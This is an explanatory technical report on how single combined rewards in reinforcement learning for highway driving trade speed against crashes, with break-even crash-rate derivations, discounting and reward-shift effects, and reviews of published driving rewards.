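# Safety and performance in one reinforcement learning reward: how the trade-off arises and how to separate the two

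## A car, a highway and a single reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Designers use the method when they can recognise a good result but cannot write down the steps that lead to it, as in robot control or driving. Often they also want the result to be safe. They usually ask for both by adding a bonus for doing the task well and a penalty for unsafe events into one combined reward, which any standard learning algorithm can use. But the sum also fixes how much extra performance makes up for an unsafe event, and a designer can easily set that amount without ever working it out.

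*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which this happened. The agent drove a simulated car on a four-lane highway. It lost 1 point for a crash and gained 0.4 for each step at full speed. In the first million steps, it learned to crash less often by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. It then spent more and more time in the right lane, and by four million steps its survival rate had reached 0.85. With further training, however, the agent sped up and crashed more often, because the extra speed gained more points than the extra crashes lost. A single run can't show how often such a reversal occurs.

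### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, a reward function and a discount factor.

The state is the situation on the road at one moment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) build the state mainly from 25 numbers: the position along and across the road, speed in both directions, and heading of the car and four neighbours. An action is a command such as "faster" or "change to the left lane". "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Real agents rarely see enough for this to hold exactly. For example, the car in Rachum and colleagues' simulator shares the road with fifty vehicles but observes only the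 four closest ahead of it.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. One drive from start to finish is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the car makes one decision a second. With γ = 0.98, a crash ten seconds ahead enters the sum at 82% of its full penalty, and with γ = 0.8 at only 11%. A low discount factor therefore makes the car short-sighted, whatever the penalty for crashing.

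The policy is trained to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the traffic the car might meet. Because the MDP only lowers the reward for crashing and doesn't forbid it, a policy that crashes in one drive out of ten can have a higher expected return than one that never crashes, if its other nine drives are fast enough and the crash penalty is small enough.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Imagine the car at 25 m/s, closing on a lorry. Q("faster") includes the small bonus for the next second and also the risk of what may follow, while Q("slower") gives up the bonus for a lower risk. For the best possible policy the action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

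Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. If a crash ends the episode, the second term is zero, so the car loses all the reward it could have collected in the rest of the drive, on top of the explicit penalty.

Value-based methods, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), train a neural network to estimate Q and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods, such as the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that Rachum and colleagues used, adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise expected return. Both optimise for expected return, so any flaw in the reward affects both.

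### The highway-env task and its reward

Rachum and colleagues' simulator is a port of highway-env, an open-source driving simulator that Edouard Leurent released in 2018 and that is widely used in research. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and it uses the simplest kind of combined reward.

By default, the road has four lanes and 50 other vehicles, according to the *Highway* page of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the simulator. The agent makes one decision a second, and an episode lasts 40 seconds unless the agent crashes first. The other vehicles follow fixed rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, with some random variation between drivers. The agent has five actions: faster, slower, keep, left and right. These change a target speed and a target lane, and built-in controllers handle the throttle and steering, according to the Farama Foundation's *Actions*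 page. The agent therefore decides how fast to go and when to change lanes, but doesn't have to learn how to hold the car in its lane.

The general form of the reward, which the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page gives for most of the simulator's driving tasks, is

R = a(v − vmin)/(vmax − vmin) − b·collision

where v is the car's speed, vmin and vmax are the ends of the range that counts, and "collision" is 1 in a step with a crash and 0 otherwise. The coefficients a and b hold the exchange rate. On the highway a is 0.4 and b is 1, and speed counts between 20 and 30 m/s. Below 20 m/s the speed term is zero, and above 30 m/s it stays at 0.4. The highway task adds up to 0.1 for driving on the right, with nothing for the leftmost lane and the full amount for the rightmost.

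Finally, the Farama Foundation source code rescales the total so that the worst case, −1, becomes 0 and the best, 0.5, becomes 1.

| One second of driving | Sum of the terms | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s in the leftmost lane | 0 | 0.67 |
| 25 m/s in the rightmost lane | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| 30 m/s in the rightmost lane | 0.5 | 1 |
| A crash | −1 to −0.5 | 0 to 0.33 |

Scaling rewards by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but shifting them can change it when a policy affects how long the episode lasts, as it does here because a crash ends the episode early. The documentation nevertheless justifies the rescaling on the ground that neither operation changes the optimal policy. Ignoring discounting, a constant bonus per second adds four times as much reward for a car that drives for 40 seconds as for one that crashes after ten. The ban on negative rewards on the same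 page reflects this problem, since an agent that expects only losses may do best to crash early and stop them. The original and rescaled versions of the highway reward can therefore favour different driving. Rachum and colleagues define their reward in the original form and rescale it for benchmarking.

The developers of highway-env deliberately gave the default reward no term for keeping a safe distance. They wanted the reward to be as simple as possible, so that adequate behaviour would emerge through learning without their having to specify every aspect of good driving. A driver who might lose points in a crash has a reason to leave a gap, since the vehicle in front could brake at any time, but the size of the gap depends on a and b. If tailgating gains more reward than the occasional crash loses, the best policy is to tailgate. The developers call the choice of a reward that produces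 realistic driving "a challenging problem, that we do not address in this project", so it would be unfair to treat the default values as a proposal for a real car. The values are useful here because they are public and easy to check.

### Speed and crashes as separate scores

Two very different drivers can earn the same return, so one has to record speed and safety separately to see the trade-off between them. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in highway-env in *Are LLMs The Way Forward*. They trained one DQN agent for 20,000 steps and another for 50,000, on a faster variant of the task with fewer lanes and vehicles. For comparison, they had small language models drive directly. Each model received the speed and the time to collision in each lane as text, and answered with the number of an action. They then tested each driver 100 times on the full highway.

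| Driver | Drives with a crash | Speed score | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 20,000 steps | 37% | 0.83 | 28.3 m/s |
| DQN, 50,000 steps | 11% | 0.68 | 26.8 m/s |
| Qwen3-14B (language model) | 13% | 0.23 | 22.3 m/s |

The speed score runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. On these figures, the longer-trained DQN dominates Qwen3-14B because it was faster and crashed less. Neither DQN agent dominates the other, since one is faster and the other safer. Both lie on the Pareto frontier here, which is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether an extra 1.5 m/s is worth 26 more crashes in every hundred drives. Whoever sets the coefficients of a combined reward makes that decision in advance.

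Being on the frontier is a modest achievement. A second language model, Gemma3-12B, crashed in 9% of its drives and had a speed score of 0.07. No driver in the table dominates it either, although it barely went faster than 20 m/s and its prompt had asked for about 30 m/s where that was safe. The data are also limited, because Anvar and colleagues used one random seed for training and the gaps between 9%, 11% and 13% are only two drives each, which chance could easily produce. The differences in speed are far larger. A frontier drawn from a handful of drivers also shows only what those drivers achieved, and a better-trained policy might beat all of them on both scores.

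### A wrong objective or failed learning

When a trained car drives dangerously, watching it isn't enough to tell whether the objective is wrong or learning has failed. The objective is wrong if the reward scores the dangerous driving higher than any safe alternative. If a safe alternative scores higher and the agent has not found it, learning has failed.

Comparing expected returns shows whether the fault lies in the reward or the learning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a reward function ranks policies, whichever algorithm does the learning. One can therefore compare the expected return of the dangerous policy with that of a safe one. If the dangerous policy has the higher return, a better algorithm or longer training will only bring the car closer to maximising that reward. If the safe policy has the higher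 return, the learning needs repair, and changing the reward may only hide the fault. The paper includes a check of this kind among eight for reward designers, in which they consider whether the reward encourages a pattern of bad behaviour seen in learned policies.

In an older experiment, the collisions seem to come from failed learning. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a variant of DQN without a safety check, and the agent never learned a decent policy and always ended in a collision. With the check, the trained agent averaged about −0.025 per decision, close to the maximum of zero, so good driving was possible and scored well. A full diagnosis would still require comparing rewards over whole episodes, because when no reward is positive, a crash also stops the agent from collecting more penalties.

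Anvar and colleagues' two DQN agents are harder to interpret. Both learned from the same reward, but the agent trained for longer drove more slowly and crashed less, with crashes falling from 37% to 11%. The simplest explanation is that many of the first agent's crashes happened because it hadn't learned enough. Anvar and colleagues take the slowdown as a sign that it is hard to balance several aims with reinforcement learning unless the reward is carefully tuned. But Rachum and colleagues' agent also became slower and safer at first, and sped up only after four million steps. The algorithms and set-ups differ, so a DQN agent might not follow the same course. Still, Rachum and colleagues' result means that a low crash rate early in training is weak evidence that the reward favours safe driving.

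Changing the weights while keeping the same learning algorithm shows the reward's influence more directly. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) reports figures for three PPO drivers in recorded traffic scenes. Their rewards weighted collisions and leaving the road equally, at 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0, and the drivers collided in 4.4%, 0.5% and 0.0% of cases respectively. The most cautious driver also reached its goal most often, in 99.8% of cases against 95.6% for the most aggressive, so this test showed no visible trade-off between safety and reaching the goal. The goal rate doesn't measure travel time, though, which caution would increase on a highway.

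A wrong objective is the harder of the two faults to deal with, because better learning does not correct it and may make it worse. For the highway reward, we can calculate the crash rate at which driving fast no longer earns more reward than driving slowly. Some remedies keep a single reward but design it more carefully. Others handle safety separately by limiting expected crashes, giving safety strict priority over speed, or leaving the reward unchanged and blocking dangerous actions before the car carries them out.

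## How a combined reward puts a price on a crash

A fast car earns more reward per second than a slow one as long as it stays on the road. It also earns more in total if it almost never crashes, but less if it crashes within a few seconds. The break-even crash rate is the point between these extremes where fast, risky driving and slow, crash-free driving earn the same total under the combined reward. The coefficients, the discount factor and the rule that a crash ends the episode determine this rate.

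### Deriving the break-even crash rate

This example uses two simplified drivers in highway-env. The slow one stays at 20 m/s in the rightmost lane and never crashes. The fast one stays at 30 m/s in the same lane and has a constant probability h of crashing in each second that it is still driving. The road has no end. The slow driver earns a reward of s per second. The fast driver earns f in each second without a crash and c in the second it crashes, then nothing after that.

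The slow driver's return is s + γs + γ²s + …, which adds up to

V_slow = s/(1 − γ)

The fast driver crashes in the next second with probability h and collects c. Otherwise it collects f and faces the same prospects again, one second later and therefore discounted once:

V_fast = h·c + (1 − h)(f + γ·V_fast)

At break-even the two returns are equal, so we can put s/(1 − γ) in place of V_fast on both sides. Solving for h gives

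h = (f − s) / (f − c + γs/(1 − γ))

The numerator is the extra reward the fast driver gains per second. The denominator is the reward it loses by crashing, which is f − c in the second of the crash plus γs/(1 − γ), the discounted value of the driving it can no longer do.

With the simulator's default settings and rescaling, f is 1, s is 0.733 and c is 0.333. The second in which the car crashes still scores above zero because the car is assumed to keep its speed and lane, and so collects the points for both. The break-even rates below are calculated from the simulator's defaults and the assumptions just listed, and don't appear in its documentation.

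With γ = 0.8, the fast driver gains 0.267 per second and loses 0.667 + 2.933 = 3.6 in a crash. The break-even rate is 0.267/3.6, or about 0.074 crashes per second. That is one crash every 13.5 seconds on average, or every 400 metres at 30 m/s. With γ = 0.99, the loss rises to 73.3 and the break-even rate falls to about 0.0036 crashes per second, which is one every 4.6 minutes or 8.2 km.

The simplifications affect the break-even rate, but not enough to change the overall conclusion. If the fast car stays in the leftmost lane, it loses the bonus for driving on the right, and with γ = 0.8 the break-even rate drops by a quarter, to 0.056. If the slow car also crashes sometimes, the break-even rate rises, because a driver who may crash anyway has less future reward to lose. The assumption of constant risk is the least realistic, since a good policy would speed up on an empty road and slow down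 in dense traffic.

The formula only ranks two ways of driving, so it doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash either. The first of Anvar and colleagues' DQN agents crashed in 37% of its drives, which corresponds to a crash risk of about 1.1% per second if the risk is constant over 40 seconds. The default reward scores such driving well above slow, crash-free driving with γ = 0.8, but well below it with γ = 0.99, even allowing for the agent's mean speed of 28.3 m/s.

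### The effect of the discount factor

The collision penalty contributes 0.667 to the loss at both values of γ, and the rest is future reward that the car forgoes. The penalty is less than a fifth of the total loss at γ = 0.8 and less than a hundredth at γ = 0.99. The coefficients a and b alone therefore don't show how strongly the reward discourages crashes.

The simulator's own tutorial, highway-env's *Getting Started*, uses the lower value, a discount factor of 0.8, to train a DQN agent for 20,000 steps. The tutorial runs the faster variant of the task, where episodes last 30 seconds, but the time limit hardly matters at this discount factor because a reward 30 seconds away has about a thousandth of its full weight. Someone who copies the example therefore trains a car with settings under which full speed is worth a crash every 13.5 seconds.

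With γ = 0.99 the time limit does matter. The figure of 4.6 minutes assumes that the drive continues indefinitely. If the learning algorithm treats the 40-second limit as the end of the drive, a crash can lose at most the reward from the rest of those 40 seconds, and the break-even rate rises from 0.0036 to about 0.017, or roughly one crash a minute.

Without discounting, the slow car earns 40 × 0.733 = 29.33 points over a 40-second drive. A fast car that crashes in its thirtieth second earns 29 points for the first 29 seconds and 0.33 for the last, which is also 29.33. The fast car earns less than the slow car only if it crashes before its thirtieth second. If the risk of crashing is the same in every second, fast and slow driving earn the same on average when about 48% of fast drives end in a crash.

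The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a time step. Many driving simulations use steps of a tenth of a second, so a discount factor of 0.99 per step amounts to 0.904 per second. In the highway example, that would raise the break-even rate to 0.035, or about one crash every half minute instead of one every 4.6 minutes. Published papers often omit these details. Of ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. They had to ask the researchers about the other nine.

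Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to learning that doesn't belong in the definition of a driving task, and they calculate their own returns without it. That is a reasonable view of what the designer wants, but the algorithm maximises the discounted sum, so a discount factor chosen to make learning easier also changes which policy is best. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list "Misalignment by discounting" as a separate problem.

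### Adding a constant to every reward

The rescaling in highway-env adds 1 to every reward and then divides by 1.5. Only the addition affects the break-even rate. The addition doesn't change f − s or f − c, but it raises s in the last term of the denominator, which is the value of future driving.

Before rescaling, the three rewards are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5. The slow car earns so little per second that a crash forfeits hardly anything beyond the penalty, and the break-even rates are far higher:

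| Discounting | Break-even rate with rescaling | Without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8, endless road | 0.074 (a crash every 13.5 s) | 0.29 (every 3.5 s) |
| γ = 0.99, endless road | 0.0036 (every 4.6 min) | 0.037 (every 27 s) |
| None, 40-second drive | 0.016 (every 62 s) | 0.099 (every 10 s) |

In the last row, the fast car without rescaling breaks even when 98% of its drives end in a crash. Forty seconds of slow driving earn 4 points, and so do nine seconds of fast driving followed by a crash in the tenth second (9 × 0.5 − 0.5). Rescaling, which looks like a change of units, cuts the break-even rate by a factor of four to ten. This makes the reward considerably stricter about crashes, even though the collision penalty was not changed.

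*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the same difficulty when an algorithm learns a function from people's choices between stretches of behaviour and then uses it as a reward. Adding a constant to the function doesn't change how well it fits those choices, but when tasks vary in length, the constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. The paper's remedy is to continue every finished episode with endless steps worth zero, so that the algorithm has to learn the other values relative to that zero.

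### When an early crash pays

Adding a negative constant has the opposite effect and can make crashing worthwhile. Suppose a designer wants the reward to measure shortfalls from ideal driving, and so subtracts 0.5 from each of the original highway rewards. A perfect second now scores 0, a slow second −0.4 and a crash −1, which leaves their order unchanged. But slow, crash-free driving now returns −2 with γ = 0.8 and −40 with γ = 0.99, while a car that crashes in the first second gets −1 and nothing more. Crashing immediately therefore scores better than driving slowly. Fast driving scores better than both at any crash rate below 100%, so there is no break-even rate.

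The Farama Foundation forbids negative rewards in the simulator for this reason. The same problem occurs outside driving. In a pendulum task in *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2023), every step has a negative reward, and the evaluation stops early if the pendulum doesn't move. A controller that does nothing then scores better than one that balances the pendulum for the whole episode. Since no step can score below −16.27, adding 16.28 to each step makes every reward positive, so lasting longer always raises the score. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks, isolates the effect in two small problems that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. The best policy is to keep moving when each step earns +1 and to end the episode when each step earns −1.

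*Reward Redesign*, a page of project documentation that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a PPO agent that controlled a car on a ring road in the traffic simulator SUMO. The reward penalised strong acceleration and deviations from a target speed and a target gap, so it could never rise above zero. With SUMO's built-in collision avoidance switched off, a typical step scored about −0.5, and a full episode of 5,000 steps about −2,500. The collision penalty was 1. By crashing at step 100, the agent avoided about 2,400 points of further losses, and it learned to crash early. Discounting would have weakened this incentive but not removed it. With γ = 0.99, driving forever at −0.5 per step is worth −50, still far worse than the −1 for crashing.

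The project solved this by measuring how far each step's score was from the worst possible score, then dividing by that worst score. Rewards then ran from 0 to 1, and a crash earned 0. According to the page, a safety layer that had failed to stop the collisions worked after this change. The page gives no crash counts to compare, so the diagnosis rests mainly on the arithmetic, which is hard to dispute.

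Two common fixes are a bonus for every step in which the episode continues and an extra penalty for ending it. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends either, and says that earlier work had not stressed the danger enough. In the break-even formula, both increase what the car loses by crashing. The total bonus lost grows with the length of the remaining drive, but a fixed penalty does not, so a penalty that suits a short episode may be far too small for a long one.

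### Two tests of published driving rewards

Highway-env is a research tool with a deliberately simple reward. Knox and colleagues checked whether researchers who set out to train a driver design their rewards more carefully. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, published between 2017 and 2020, and studied ten in detail. They could estimate the return of a complete drive for nine of the ten. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.

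The first test by Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that any suitable group of people would prefer the parked car, so a reward that gives the crash a higher return ranks the two wrongly. Seven of the nine rewards made this mistake, though one of the seven came from a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by the safety standards of real roads.

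Their estimates for five of the nine rewards show how large the gaps were:

| Task and year | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking, 2019 | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians, 2019 | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

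In the first three rows, the penalty for a crash is tiny compared with the reward the car earns before it. The CARLA reward gave 1 point per metre of progress. It subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for ending up entirely in the wrong lane, so a serious crash cancelled the reward for about two metres of driving. In the roundabout task, the car gained 5 points for every tenth of a second at 5 m/s and lost 10 in a collision, which is what it gained in about two tenths of a second at that speed.

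The estimates depend on assumptions about route length, speed and the moment of the crash. For instance, when a paper gave too little information to estimate the route length, Knox and colleagues assumed one kilometre. The gaps are several hundred points, so other plausible assumptions would be unlikely to reverse the order. Their appendix wrongly gives −515.71 for the crash among pedestrians. The reward function they list for that paper yields −2,342, as in the table, and their final result for the paper agrees with that figure, so the error doesn't affect the result.

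The second test measures how much risk a reward allows, and they applied it to the two rewards that had ranked the parked car above the crash. It adds the third outcome, safe arrival, and asks what probability p of arriving would make it equally good to set out or to stay parked:

G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

For the intersection, p is 0.835. Under this reward, setting out scores as highly as staying put even if about one crossing in six ends in a collision. To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted p into distance. For every crashed trip there are p/(1 − p) successful ones, and the crashed trip covers half the route, so the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of the route. For the crossing, which is about 20 metres long, this gives 0.11 km per crash. The reward for driving among pedestrians was the strictest of the nine, with p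 = 0.962 and 1.02 km per crash.

For a human comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would crash by multiplying the crash risk for drivers of that age by 37. Society lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, so the acceptable risk is presumably below the drunk teenager's. None of the nine rewards required driving safer than the drunk teenager's. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be judged acceptable, which implies that the teenager would crash about once every 2,000 km. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more to change the conclusion.

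Highway-env's default reward also fails the first test if we treat staying off the highway as worth 0, as Knox and colleagues did for the overtaking task. After rescaling, no reward is negative, so any drive, even one that ends in a crash, scores at least as well as not driving. Without rescaling, driving at full speed for twenty seconds and crashing in the last second still earns 9 points. The break-even crash rate applies the same reasoning to the choice between driving fast and driving slowly. Even its stricter value of 8.2 km per crash is far below the drunk teenager's 2,000 km.

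### The case for lenient penalties

Researchers may have a practical reason for such small penalties. Early in training, a car crashes constantly. If each crash carries a large penalty, standing still earns more reward than driving badly, so the car learns to stand still. It then gathers no driving experience and never becomes good enough for driving to earn more reward than standing still. On this view, a lenient penalty is meant to help the car learn and doesn't reflect how much risk the researchers consider acceptable.

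Knox and colleagues accept that the danger exists but argue that training can avoid it without a lenient objective. Designers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They could also define the true reward with the risk tolerance that people want on real roads, begin training with a smaller collision penalty, and gradually raise it to its true value as the car improves. Knox and colleagues add that the right degree of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives, so no fixed penalty can suit both early training and the finished car.

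The second part of the answer is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any particular training method. A penalty small enough for a beginner is too small for an expert, so a designer who never raises it will end up with an expert trained to the beginner's standard. Knox and colleagues didn't test whether gradually raising the penalty works in practice, and they list such a demonstration as future research.

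More recent results confirm that cars can learn to stand still, but they give limited support to the objection, which concerns agents that stop even though driving would score better. In the experiments in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), an agent trained with only a sparse penalty for collisions covered just 14 metres per episode. A parked car gets the highest possible return under that reward, so the agent had found the best policy. Another agent in the same comparison had a weighted reward for speed, lane keeping and smooth steering, with a penalty for collisions. It was the fastest of the baselines at 25 km/h, with a collision rate of 0.293 and 2.7 collisions per kilometre. Without the expected returns, one can't tell whether its reward favoured such driving or the agent had learned badly.

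### Driving rewards since the survey

No later study appears to have repeated both tests on a new collection of rewards. The closest successor, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), sorts the terms of recent driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers it covers still add their terms together, often without explicit weights. The simplest safety term is still a fixed penalty for a collision. According to the review, this penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other rewards. The break-even rate is one way to interpret it.

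Some recent rewards still seem to have this problem. The reward in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 points per unit of forward distance, a smaller bonus for speed and 10 points for arrival, and subtracts 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, driving 3.3 metres makes up for a collision, so on any route longer than about seven metres, a car that crashes halfway scores higher than one that stays parked.

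*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a car 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for a collision with another vehicle or 15 for a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. If we count only these final rewards and give a parked car 0, driving has the same expected reward as staying parked when five in seven trips end in a collision with a vehicle, or five in eight with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest arrive. Rewards for speed and progress would change these figures. The calculations also cover only the reward, and a separate safeguard could still make the trained car careful. Two examples can't show how common such rewards are.

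Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks. Because driving is so complex, they consider at least one of those checks impractical to do by hand, namely whether the reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour. They call for an automatic method.

Some partial methods now exist. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a small state machine and uses a verification program to search for violations before training starts. One query checks that, once the car is in an unsafe situation, gains from other terms can't offset the safety penalty. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, to measure how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. In a study with 11 participants, those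 who had the score reported a lower workload and more often picked the reward that led to better policies. However, they chose between finished rewards, and the paper leaves the harder task of writing one from scratch to future work.

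## Why a larger collision penalty is not enough

If a reward penalises crashes too lightly, the obvious remedy is a larger penalty. Suppose a designer wants fast driving to score worse than slow driving whenever the fast car crashes more than once per million kilometres. This standard is strict but not absurd, since the estimates by Knox and colleagues imply that even sober American drivers aged 16 or 17 cover about 75,000 km per crash.

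### A penalty of 13 million

At 30 m/s, a car takes 33 million seconds to drive a million kilometres, so the highest acceptable crash rate, one per million kilometres, is about 3 per 100 million seconds. The fast car gains 0.4 points per second over the slow one. For crashes at that rate to cancel the gain, the penalty for each must be 0.4/0.00000003, or about 13 million points, compared with the default of 1. The 13 million figure is this report's own calculation from the break-even formula and the simulator's original, unscaled reward, not a published result. The discount factor and the rescaling made a large difference at the default penalty, but they hardly matter here because the future reward lost in a crash is tiny compared with 13 million.

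A car can still be much safer than its reward requires if driving safely barely slows it down. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites Gigaflow, a 2025 system that learned by driving among copies of itself and reportedly covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The paper models its own reward on Gigaflow's. Under that reward, a collision at 10 m/s loses the car at most 2 points, while each waypoint on the route earns 0.25. If Gigaflow's penalties were of a similar size, a low crash rate doesn't require a penalty in the millions. But such a car is safe only because safety and speed seldom conflict in its traffic. Where they do conflict, a small penalty still leaves the faster choice better rewarded. The paper reports that its own cars collide too often for real roads.

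### Learning from one crash a year

At the acceptable crash rate, a car that drives day and night crashes once in 386 days. In every other second, it receives at most half a point. The standard deviation of the reward per second is therefore about 2,300 points, almost all of it due to that one crash, and the algorithm has to detect a speed bonus of 0.4 points against this noise.

Averaging over more driving reduces the noise slowly. After 386 days of driving, the standard error of the average reward is still as large as the speed bonus, and reducing it to a tenth of the bonus takes 106 years. Learning algorithms update the policy much sooner. If each update uses a million seconds of driving, 97% of updates include no crash, so driving fast appears to have no downside. In most of the others, a single crash lowers the average by 13 points per second, over 30 times the speed bonus.

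Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, state the problem for whole manoeuvres. A car learns to overtake. With probability p the attempt ends in an accident and returns −r, and otherwise it returns something between −1 and 1, depending on how well the overtaking went. Accidents lower the expected return by p·r. If p·r is small compared with 1, a reckless policy that completes more overtakings can score higher than a careful one. To keep the accident probability down to p, the designer must therefore make r much larger than 1/p. Their lemma gives the consequence for the variance of the return R:

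Var[R] ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)² ≈ p·r²

The proof uses the fact that a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Accidents alone contribute p·r² to the mean of the squares. The mean can't be further from zero than p·r + (1 − p), because all the other returns lie between −1 and 1. Subtracting the square of that bound gives the inequality, and when p is very small and r is at least 1/p, the subtracted term is comparatively small. In the paper's example, the probability of an accident is one in a billion. If we take r to be ten billion, the return has a mean of about −10 and a standard deviation of over 300,000.

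High variance in the return makes policy-gradient updates noisy. Policy-gradient methods multiply each drive's return by the parameter change that would make its actions more likely, then average over many drives. The standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on the action chosen, from the return. The average update stays the same, and a well-chosen baseline makes individual updates vary less. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough here, because the algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the same returns, and the estimate would be just as noisy.

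This argument is brief and unproven, but it is convincing. A constant baseline shifts all returns equally and leaves their spread unchanged. A baseline that depends on the situation could do better. If most crashes follow tailgating, for instance, an estimate that is already low while the car tailgates will be closer to the return after a crash. But the network can learn that tailgating is dangerous only from crashes, and it encounters one in 386 days.

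Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that if the probability of an accident per drive is p, an algorithm needs on average 1/p drives to see one. This sets a minimum number of drives for any method that learns from the expected return, and they conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part of the system. The minimum is easier to reach in simulation. One of Sisask and colleagues' two networks went through 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. At the acceptable crash rate, that much driving would include about 600 crashes. The minimum also applies only if dangerous situations are as rare as in ordinary traffic.

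### Making crashes more common in training

With importance sampling, a simulator stages dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic, and the learning algorithm gives each one proportionally less weight. If every kind of crash becomes a thousand times as frequent and gets a thousandth of its normal weight, expected values stay the same, but the car crashes every nine hours and the standard deviation of the weighted reward falls from 2,300 to about 73. The improvement is smaller if the simulator leaves out some kinds of crash, because those stay as rare and as noisy as before. A wrong estimate of how rare a situation is in real traffic also changes how much crashes count relative to speed.

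Without the correction, oversampling crashes works much like a larger penalty. A 13,000-point penalty for crashes that occur a thousand times too often has the same effect on the average as a 13-million-point penalty for crashes at their natural rate. Replaying crashes more often than other moments can have a similar effect on an agent that learns from stored experience, as DQN does.

*Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment* (2025) used a simulated city with looser vehicle dynamics, where cars collided often, because collisions under realistic dynamics were too rare for a statistical test. Averaged over three random seeds, training increased the distance that the cars travelled by 345%, from 339 to 1,509 metres. This increase does not show whether the cars crashed less. Results from such a city also may not carry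 over to normal traffic, because looser vehicle dynamics change how crashes happen as well as how often.

Another approach is to use a distributional method, which learns the whole spread of possible returns. A risk-averse version might then maximise the average return over the worst 5% of drives. If fewer than 5% of drives end in a crash, each crash counts twenty times as much as in an ordinary average, so the penalty could be about a twentieth of the size. It would still have to exceed 600,000, and the estimate can't reflect crashes until the car has had one. Oversampling therefore helps far more when crashes are very rare.

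### Heavy penalties and crawling cars

Early in training, the problem is instead that crashes are far too common. The less-trained of Anvar and colleagues' two DQN agents had a crash risk of about 1.1% per second. With a penalty of 13 million, it would lose roughly 150,000 points per second on average. The agent would have to become hundreds of thousands of times safer before driving fast scored as well as driving slowly without crashing. Until then, it scores highest by slowing down or stopping, and the case for lenient penalties is based on this danger.

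Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) encountered this problem on a simulated highway in *Tactical decision making for autonomous trucks by deep reinforcement learning*. Their truck had to cover 2,200 metres among 15 cars within 500 decisions. A PPO agent chose the lane, speed and gap to the vehicle in front, and conventional controllers carried out its choices. The reward, in euros, subtracted the cost of electricity and the driver's time, added 2.78 on arrival, and subtracted 100 for a collision, a near collision or leaving the road. Pathare and colleagues kept these deductions fixed and multiplied the payment for arrival by 1, 5, 10 or 20, so the penalties became smaller relative to the reward for finishing.

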